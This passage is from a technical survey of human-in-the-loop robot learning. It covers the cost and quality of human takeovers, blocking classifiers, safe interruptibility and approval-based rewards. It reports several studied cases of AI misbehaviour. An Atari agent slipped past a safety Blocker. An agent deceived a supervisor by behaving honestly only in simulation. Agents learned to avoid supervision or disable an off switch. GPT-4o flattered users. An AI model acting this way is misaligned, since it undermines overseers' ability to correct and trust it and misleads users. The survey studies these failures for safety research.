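| Total | 28, plus resets between demonstrations | 98 | 98 |

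HIL-SERL needs about 20 minutes of human steering, compared with 28 minutes for 200 demonstrations, but somebody has to be in the room for more than an hour and a half. In Luo and colleagues' tests, its success rate was 100%, compared with 12% for training on the demonstrations.

Automatic corrections save the operator 11 minutes of steering, but they reduce the operator's total time only if the operator can stop watching and do something else, such as supervise a second robot.

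The share of steps under human control is also an unreliable measure of labour, because it depends on when the operator chooses to step in. In *ROVE*, people controlled the robot for 25.5% of the time when it erased a whiteboard but only 4.5% when it put bread into a toaster. Operators usually let the robot miss the toaster slot three to five times before they took over, and this time counted as autonomous operation. Two papers from one research group report different human shares for wiping a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, 30.5% in *UniIntervene* and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*, with a success rate of 85% in both.

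### What people do when they supervise

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers judged these takeovers using a reference policy and value function, which they trained separately for each task with reinforcement learning.

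Before people took over, the value of the state had levelled off or fallen over several steps. Compared with the best available action, the arm's actions were worth about the same whether or not somebody was about to take over, which suggests that people were responding to a lack of recent progress rather than to a single bad move.

A simple rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the takeover steps in data not used to design it, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real takeovers. A rule based on the quality of the last action identified 45%, and 11% of the steps it flagged were real. Recent progress therefore predicted takeovers better, but more than four in five of that rule's alarms were still false.

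This matters for RLIF, which gives a reward of −1 to the last action before a takeover. If the operator is reacting to a stall, that action may be no worse than the ten before it. Discounting passes some of the penalty back to earlier actions, but the largest share may fall on the wrong action.

The corrections were mediocre. The person's action had a higher value than the arm's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of them. On average, actions during takeovers left the arm 3.16 times as far from finishing as the best action in the same state would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. A ratio of 3.16 means that if the best action would leave the module 20 steps from being seated, the action taken would leave it 63 steps away. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended further from its goal than it started.

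These numbers may somewhat overstate human error. The reference value function learned from its own policy's experience, so it could undervalue a sound approach that the policy rarely tried, such as grasping an object from the other side. The participants also had to work from two camera views, and they could move the gripper but not rotate it. Even so, a takeover is clearly weaker evidence of the right action than a demonstration.

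### Delay, disagreement and fatigue

One problem is delay. Knox and Stone assumed that people react 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late, which is two to six actions for a robot arm that acts ten times a second. Taking over a humanoid robot is slower still. The operator first has to match the robot's pose, and *ROVE* reports that even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time adapting before they make any progress. These movements stay in the recording even if the pause is cut.

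Demonstrations also vary between supervisors, and between one supervisor's own attempts. Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. The operator picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but the movements varied widely where precision mattered. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125.

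The researchers then trained policies with each operator's corrections. After an hour, HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 63%, with a confidence interval that extended down to 40%. Their own method, SiLRI, was steadier, at around 74%. These results are suggestive at best because each method had only two training runs.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Liu assumes fatigue and uneven response times when arguing for automated supervision. Operators plausibly make worse corrections in the second hour than in the first. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same operators through long sessions while holding the robot's skill constant, because the robot's mistakes also change as it learns.

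### Learning from imperfect corrections

If corrections are useful on average but often wrong, an algorithm should let them influence the policy without fully determining it. Q-OIL does this by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step of a takeover, so the policy tries similar actions more often.

An ordinary value function would pass this bonus back to whatever came before the takeover. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the operator steers for 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, the bonuses add up to about 2, which is twice the reward for seating the module. The arm could then learn to get into trouble so that the operator would rescue it. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two value functions:

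$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$
$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here b is the bonus, which is zero outside takeovers. The policy maximises the second function, but both functions take the value of the next state from the first, so the bonus does not affect the values of earlier steps. As takeovers become rare, the two functions converge and the task reward alone guides the policy.

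In a two-arm test, the robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation but had no bonus succeeded in none after 36 takeovers. In simulations, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when corrections were perfect but fell behind as the researchers made them worse.

SiLRI instead varies the amount of imitation by state. Zhao and colleagues fit a model to the operator's demonstrations and takeovers. For each state, the model gives the operator's average action β(s) and how much the operator's actions vary, σ(s). The policy then minimises

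$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term favours actions with a high value, and the second favours actions close to the operator's. The weight λ(s) rises when the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1, and otherwise falls towards zero. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the operator's vary by 0.02 while lifting the module, the limit is 0.22. If they vary by 0.2 at the slot, the limit is 1.3, so the policy can depart much further from the operator's actions there. In a cabinet-opening task, the average weight began above 1 and settled at about 0.3, which gave the value term 77% of the total weight.

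Across eight tasks, Zhao and colleagues report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. The gap in final performance was widest in hanging the knot, where SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test attempts and HIL-SERL in none. HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, but its success rate during training fell to 40% as it received more poor corrections. A version of SiLRI with a constant imitation weight also started well on another task and then declined. A version without any imitation did about as well as the full method but took 13 minutes longer.

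The operators also followed a procedure meant to keep them from helping too much. They completed the first three to five attempts themselves. After that, if the robot went badly off course, they let it continue until time ran out. They stepped in early only if it had made the same error twice in the same place, and they gave a complete demonstration after five failures in a row.

Zhao and colleagues report that even an unskilled operator can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice, while the learning methods needed at least 60 minutes to produce a workable policy. SiLRI also became much less reliable when the researchers moved the knot just before the robot grasped it, succeeding in 53% of attempts.

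SiLRI has a further weakness in principle, because it treats consistency as a sign of quality. If an operator makes the same mistake every time in a given state, σ(s) is low there, so SiLRI holds the policy closely to the mistaken action.

*ROVE* evaluates corrections by their results. It starts with a vision-language-action model and divides each takeover into a hesitant adaptation phase and a recovery phase. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and a failed attempt carries a penalty of 500. The end of the adaptation phase also carries a penalty of 500, so the states leading up to it receive a low value even if the operator later finishes the task.

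ROVE's value function is deliberately optimistic. It weights errors by 0.7 when an outcome is better than predicted and by 0.3 when it is worse. If half of the recoveries from a state take 20 steps and half take 80, an ordinary average gives −50, but ROVE's estimate is −38, closer to what a good recovery achieves. The algorithm labels the 30% of action sequences that gain the most value as good and trains the model to favour them.

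Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at loading the toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every correction, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had. Where the phases are divided may also matter. With all other settings the same, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, though that is a difference of only three successes in 20 trials.

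ROVE still needed a lot of human work. For each task, people supplied at least 220 demonstrations, supervised more than 230 further attempts and recorded 180 videos of themselves succeeding or failing.

### Replacing the supervisor

UniIntervene automates both the decision to step in and the correction. A value model, trained on recorded successes and failures, estimates how far the task has progressed. If progress stalls over about eight steps, the system searches a memory of past attempts for a similar situation that later turned out well. A recovery policy trained by behavioural cloning then steers the arm towards that better state. The trigger resembles what Teegavarapu and colleagues observed in people.

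*UniIntervene* reports that its method reduced the share of steps under human control across five tasks by 57%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. Average success rose by seven percentage points, from 81% to 88%; the paper's figure of an 8.6% improvement is relative. The difference in success is based on 100 test attempts per method and could easily be due to chance, so the reduction in human control is the firmer result.

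AutoSERL derives its corrections from a single demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the recorded path, a motion planner brings it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. When the arm succeeds with fewer than ten such interventions in an attempt, the system switches them off so the policy can improve on the demonstration.

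When the starting position was the same every time, AutoSERL learned to insert a plug in eight minutes and succeeded in all 50 tests. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, succeeded in none. Liu found that AutoSERL trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. On other tasks, however, *UniIntervene++* reports that AutoSERL averaged 74% and HIL-SERL 84%, and that people still controlled 14% of the steps in AutoSERL's training. Each comparison comes from a paper promoting its own system.

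Intervention rates don't count all the human work these systems still need. With AutoSERL, a person still records the demonstration, picks the two recovery points on it and marks each attempt as a success or failure. UniIntervene's memory comes partly from earlier human takeovers, so much of its human input has moved from during training to before it. Its successor, UniIntervene++, reduced human control to 0.77% of steps and reached 90% success, but it relies on demonstrations and on a program that combines movements suited to each task. Both versions of UniIntervene also keep a human override for emergencies, which requires somebody to be present.

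### How one mistake spreads

Random slips do limited damage in most of these methods because good examples outnumber them. Habits are more revealing: an operator might always press the memory module down before it is quite straight, which works 70% of the time, when straightening it first would work 95%.

| Method | Effect of the habit | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The policy presses early and succeeds about 70% of the time | Demonstrations from a better operator |
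| HG-DAgger | Each takeover adds more examples of pressing early | Corrections from a better operator |
| IRL | The inferred reward makes a jam seem cheap or straightening seem costly | A more accurate model of the operator's errors |
| Comparisons | None, unless the operator also prefers clips of early pressing | Later comparisons that focus on whether the module is seated |
| HIL-SERL | Early pressing enters the data with a value of about 0.7 | Practice, if the arm discovers that straightening is worth 0.95 |

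The mistake can carry over to new situations most with IRL. In a different slot, where pressing early nearly always jams the module, a cloned policy might fail because it wasn't trained on that slot. An arm trained on the inferred reward might correctly predict the jam and press early anyway, because the reward penalizes jams only slightly. More practice would only make the arm better at maximizing the wrong reward.

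HIL-SERL can recover because its reward does not come from the operator's movements. But the arm has to try straightening the module, and it may never do so if the operator takes over at the first sign of a tilt. An imitation term also slows recovery, particularly if, like SiLRI's, it tightens when the operator is consistent.

The ranking reverses if the operator makes the mistake in the success labels. Suppose the operator steers perfectly but marks half-inserted modules as successes when collecting examples for the classifier. Behavioural cloning is unaffected, because it never uses the labels. HIL-SERL will learn to leave the module half in, and because this takes fewer steps, discounting will favour it over a full insertion. Zhao and colleagues, citing Luo and colleagues' work on HIL-SERL, say that even a classifier with up to 95% precision on recorded data can make many errors once training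 begins, so their operators corrected its outputs with the foot pedal as the robot practised.

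## Preventing damage while the agent is learning

A mislabelled success leaves the arm with a bad policy, but the arm can also do damage before it has learned anything. It might crack the slot on its tenth training attempt, or it might finish training without an accident and then crack a slot in the factory a month later. A method that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the other.

Behavioural cloning involves almost no risk during training, because the learner only processes recordings. The danger comes in use, when distribution shift takes the policy into an unfamiliar state and there may be nobody to stop it. IRL adds a risk during training because the arm has to explore, which is risky unless it can do so in a simulator. If the inferred reward is wrong, the policy can also cause harm in use. In HIL-RL the arm explores too, but a person watches and can step in. The policy runs without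 this supervision after training.

A reward or penalty can't prevent the first accident. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or something similar. Starting from a cloned policy helps, but the paper warns that later reinforcement learning can introduce harmful behaviour that the demonstrator never showed.

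### Blocking actions before they happen

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, which they define as an action that the supervisor finds unacceptable even at the start of training. A learning car may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Their scheme works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person checks it before it takes effect.
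2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
3. The system records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions from these records.
5. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

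With the memory module, the operator might block any downward press while the module is crooked and make the arm hold still instead. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those that score above a threshold. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions, so the researchers could start low and raise it until the agent was able to learn. They used simple rules to replace blocked actions, such as substituting a fixed action or making the agent choose again. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related design by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on demonstrations.

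Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, which they slowed down while two of the researchers supervised. They chose which outcomes to treat as catastrophes, since nothing in these games really is one. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
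| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision |

Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when paired with different agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why penalties alone did not work

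For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score an agent could achieve, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them entirely.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100 games during training because it forgot what it had learned. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it, and continued training can then overwrite the lesson. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action.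 Leaving the Blocker in place makes this forgetting harmless. The comparison in Space Invaders is weaker because the algorithm there reduced every reward to 1 or −1, so one penalty could not outweigh the points from a whole game.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the agent could score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more easily than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger there, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

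Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. Retraining cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, but there were still about 100 deaths per million frames. As with Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models, reinforcement learning had exposed errors in a network that humans were no longer correcting.

### The human time that blocking takes

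Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time, C, as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N<sub>cat</sub> is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

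This was quick because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone that reliably from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. Training the Blocker therefore takes longer when the agent is safer.

Supervision also takes longer when dangers are rare or distant. If falling off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge counted as a catastrophe, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take at least a year. They suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The second option needs an alarm that never misses a new kind of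 danger, and building one is much the same problem as building a perfect Blocker.

### Taking the wheel

A human supervisor can also take over the driving, as in HG-DAgger, instead of vetoing single actions. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person at a steering wheel take over in dangerous situations while an agent learned to drive in a simulator. Their method, HACO, learns only from these takeovers and the agent's own driving, without a task reward.

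HACO gives the person's action a higher value than the agent's rejected one, an idea that Peng and colleagues later developed for real robots. It also charges the agent a cost for causing a takeover:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Here a<sub>n</sub> is the agent's action and a<sub>h</sub> is the person's. The cost applies only to the first step of a takeover, and it grows with the angle between the two actions. Suppose the agent steers slightly right and accelerates, which the system records as (0.2, 0.8). The cost is 1.88 if the person brakes, with (0.2, −0.8), but only 0.01 if the person's action is (0.3, 0.7).

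This matters because the agent may already be doing the right thing when the person takes over. When Li and colleagues applied a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover, the car learned to stay parked. With no penalty, it drove straight toward the edge of the road, where the person had always rescued it.

Each method was trained on 50 road layouts and tested on 50 others with nobody supervising. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a penalty for collisions. IWR is an imitation learning method that gives extra weight to takeovers.

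| Method | Collisions during training | Collisions per test drive | Test drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | 0.16 | 98% |
| Behavioural cloning | None | 1.00 | 1% |
| GAIL | 3,700 | 4.42 | 13% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| SAC | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HACO | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |

Cloning caused no collisions in training but almost never reached the destination, although it had an hour of good human driving to learn from. GAIL, which is closely related to IRL, did badly both during and after training. All three methods with a supervisor had few collisions in training, so the protection came mainly from the person rather than from HACO's learning rule, which accounted for the difference in test results.

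HACO and SAC ended up with equally good policies, but SAC had about 90 times as many collisions during training, mostly because it trained for longer. SAC took a million steps. HACO took 30,000, or about 50 minutes, and the person steered for just over a quarter of those steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had one collision and SAC had 2.8, although SAC's average includes a long period in which it could presumably drive fairly well.

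Supervision made training safer, but once unsupervised, the finished HACO policy was no safer than SAC's and had about five times as many collisions per drive as the human driver. The HACO agents also drove slowly and gave way often, which Li and colleagues attribute to the supervisors' habit of slowing down to rescue the car. One person took part in each experiment, and the researchers ran HG-DAgger and IWR only once, so small differences between the supervised methods mean little.

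*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) proves a bound on how often bad actions occur in this kind of training. The bound depends on how often the person misses a bad action by the agent, how often the person's own actions are bad, and how often the person intervenes. For example, if the agent proposes a bad action on 10% of steps and the person misses 2% of those, two bad actions get through per 1,000 steps. If the person also takes control on a quarter of steps and makes a mistake on 0.1% of those, that adds only 0.25 bad actions per 1,000 steps. In this example, catching the agent's bad actions matters much more than the person's own skill at the task.

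### Newer work on careful exploration

An agent that has learned from a person can get worse when it starts learning from rewards. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a simulated car's performance fell by 70% when it moved directly from human guidance to reinforcement learning. Sharing control between the human-guided policy and the new one limited the drop to 50%. Also estimating how far to trust the new policy limited it to 20% and gave the lowest safety cost of the three versions during training.

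*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent itself more cautious. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. In simulation, it also receives −1 for a safety violation, such as colliding with itself or leaving its workspace. GAINS learns the range of returns each action might lead to, as well as the average. During training, the robot considers several actions and carries out the one with the highest returns in its worst cases.

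Suppose a quick insertion returns 10 four times out of five and −1 otherwise, while a slow one always returns 7. The quick insertion averages more, at 7.8, but it returns −1 in the worst fifth of cases, so GAINS would choose the slow one. Zhang and colleagues report a 22% higher success rate than RLIF, and up to 43% better recovery when something had gone wrong. Those figures measure how well the policies perform the task, but not how much damage they do while learning it.

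### Judging behaviour before it happens

In all of these methods, the agent has to come close to a dangerous action before anyone can object. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes showing people simulated behaviour instead. Its method, ReQueST, first trains a simulator on recorded experience and uses it to generate simulated attempts at the task. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and ReQueST trains a reward model on the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with the reward model.

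ReQueST generates four kinds of attempts:

- Some are attempts on which several reward models disagree, so an answer is likely to change the predictions.
- Some have a high predicted reward, which lets the person catch reward hacking in advance.
- Some have a low predicted reward, which shows whether the model has understood what is dangerous.
- Some simply differ from everything the person has labelled so far.

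Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task in which the agent trained far from a trap and then had to start next to it. They designed the task so that ordinary practice would rarely reach the trap, and a program supplied the labels. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state without the agent visiting any, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Methods that used labels only for the agent's real attempts recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

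Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours scoring simulated clips, drawing a curve between −1 and 1 for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

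An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to collect all three apples, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent collected two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. All of those falls were by contractors while they were exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then repeated the process without the recordings that contained falls, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. Recordings of falls were apparently unnecessary because people had already given low scores to positions near the edge.

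However, people's scores measured only closeness to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would have stood next to one indefinitely. The researchers had to add a programmed bonus for eating the apple. With simple labels of good, neutral and unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

ReQueST needs safely collected training data and a simulator good enough for people to judge what they see. Reddy and colleagues collected the data by random exploration, which can itself enter unsafe states, although one simulator can serve many later tasks. Rahtz and colleagues avoided this by having people collect the data, but few people can safely explore what a helicopter can do. Their approach also works best when people can see danger coming, as at the edge of a platform. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone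 floor, there is almost no warning before the cup falls and breaks.

Simulation can also protect a robot without a person judging each attempt. *SLAC* (2025) has a simulated robot learn a set of basic movements before the real one practises a task. The training penalises large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. It used the same penalties for all of the real-robot tasks.

### Asking a person before acting

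An agent could also ask for help only when it needs to. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor a limited number of times. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

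In general, any algorithm must provably either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the share of rounds in which the agent asks can approach zero over time, while the agent does almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that the agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, so it cannot tell a lucky escape from a safe choice.

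### When live blocking can work

A supervisor can prevent only the catastrophes that become visible while there is still time to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues chose outcomes that a last-moment change of action would avert. Losing a point in Pong is different, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, give the supervisor more warning by drawing the agent's predicted path on the screen. If the path ends in a collision, the supervisor takes over before the agent gets there. The algorithm then trains the policy to prefer the supervisor's action in the current state and the first few predicted states. Extending this preference to more predicted states covers more danger, but the supervisor's action may no longer be right in the later ones.

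Sometimes the operator notices a problem too late to correct it. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the operator can then force an emergency reset, which protects the hardware and keeps the policy from learning from the hazardous state.

Human speed is another limit. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, which was possible because the researchers could slow the game down, but they couldn't do that with a falling cup. People are also inconsistent about when they would step in. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds, in which time an arm trained with HIL-SERL could get about two-thirds of the way through inserting the memory module.

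The handover can cause damage too. In *PAKT*, the operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guides the arm by hand. The controller restarts from the arm's measured position to reduce jerks, but this does not guarantee a limit on the force.

A classifier that replaces the person must also recognise dangers it has not seen. This was hard in Road Runner, where the agent benefited from finding gaps in the classifier. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more data as the agent's behaviour changes. Ordinary takeover records may be poor training data. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that supervisors tend to step in when progress stalls, so a classifier trained on their takeovers might learn to detect a stuck robot instead of a dangerous one.

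## What agents learn from being corrected and judged

Supervision can teach an agent things the supervisor never intended. If an operator often stops the robot arm near the slot, the arm may learn to line the module up first, or it may learn to work where the operator can't reach it. An agent that learns from approval may learn to do better work or only to make its work look better. What the agent learns depends largely on how the algorithm uses the person's input in its updates.

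### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. These rescues lower the expected reward for a trip to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though the designer had correctly set a higher reward for the more important outdoor job.

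An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, its policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. A single term in the algorithm's update can determine whether it has this property.

Suppose the arm can insert the module on an open bench, where success earns 1, or behind a screen, where poor lighting lowers the average reward to 0.9. On the open bench, the operator interrupts half of all attempts and makes the arm hold still until time runs out, which earns nothing. Behind the screen, the operator can't see the arm and never interrupts. Two standard algorithms update the value of moving to the bench as follows:

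$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$
$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here s′ is the state after the move. Q-learning uses the value of the best action at the bench, which is to insert the module. Ignoring discounting, this gives the move a value of 1, so the arm keeps choosing it however often the operator steps in. Sarsa uses the value of a<sub>next</sub>, the action the arm actually carries out next. Half the time the arm holds still, so the move gets a value of 0.5, and the arm learns to go behind the screen.

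Sarsa's update has no term for the operator, and it averages over everything that happens at the bench, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. When the operator interrupts, the modified algorithm replaces a<sub>next</sub> with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which brings the value of the bench back to 1.

The training data must also record the action the arm actually took. If the log records "insert" when the operator made the arm hold still, even Q-learning will estimate that inserting fails half the time. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy rather than as an event in its environment.

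The proof for Q-learning in "Safely Interruptible Agents" requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the operator always stops it in the same place. The system must therefore ignore some interruptions at first and obey a share that rises towards 100%. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets this share to 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so the system would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Faster schedules exist, but any schedule of this kind is awkward for an emergency stop because the system may ignore it.

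HIL-SERL also values the next state by what the current policy would do there, so its update is closer to Q-learning's than to Sarsa's. The proof assumes a separate stored value for every state and action, so it doesn't cover HIL-SERL, which uses neural networks. HIL-SERL's value estimates are inflated before takeovers, which suggests that the operator's actions can still affect them. RLIF penalises takeovers so that the agent learns to avoid them.

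### Overrides that depend on the policy

An override can also depend on how the agent would behave elsewhere. For example, an engineer might test a policy in simulation and refuse to let it control the real arm if it misbehaves there. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover such cases with the *modified-action Markov decision process*. This adds one function to the usual description of a task:

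$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

It gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a|s).

An agent can avoid overrides by moving to states where they are less common, as the arm did when it went behind the screen. It can also change its policy so that it triggers fewer overrides, for instance by behaving well in the engineer's simulation and badly on the real bench.

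Langlois and Everitt built a small task in which both are possible. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, the agent gets 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the attempt and the agent loses 3.

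Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
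| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always behaved honestly and chose reality would average 1.8. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most, did better by deceiving the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa takes future overrides into account but not the effect of its policy on the current override, so it avoids supervision and never learns to fool the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the algorithms with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

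Their results also show that an agent ignores overrides if its update uses the next action its policy would choose, and adapts to them if the update uses the next action that someone allowed. Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning ignores overrides while Sarsa adapts to them, and suspected that off-policy learning was the cause. But modified Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores overrides.

An algorithm that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to itself. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. Agents trained with Q-learning drank the whisky but did not disable their off switch, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can prevent both failures by logging the intended action when the whisky interferes and the executed action when a person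 does, but this requires knowing in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about.

These results describe how the algorithms behave after very long training. In the off-switch test, individual runs of modified Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that, in the same model, an agent will generally do worse if it ignores what it knows about overrides.

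### When approval separates from quality

An algorithm can leave overrides out of its value estimates, but it can't leave out a person's judgement if that judgement is the reward. The agent is then rewarded for anything that raises the score, including flattery and hiding mistakes. Studies have found that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI warned that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

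OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

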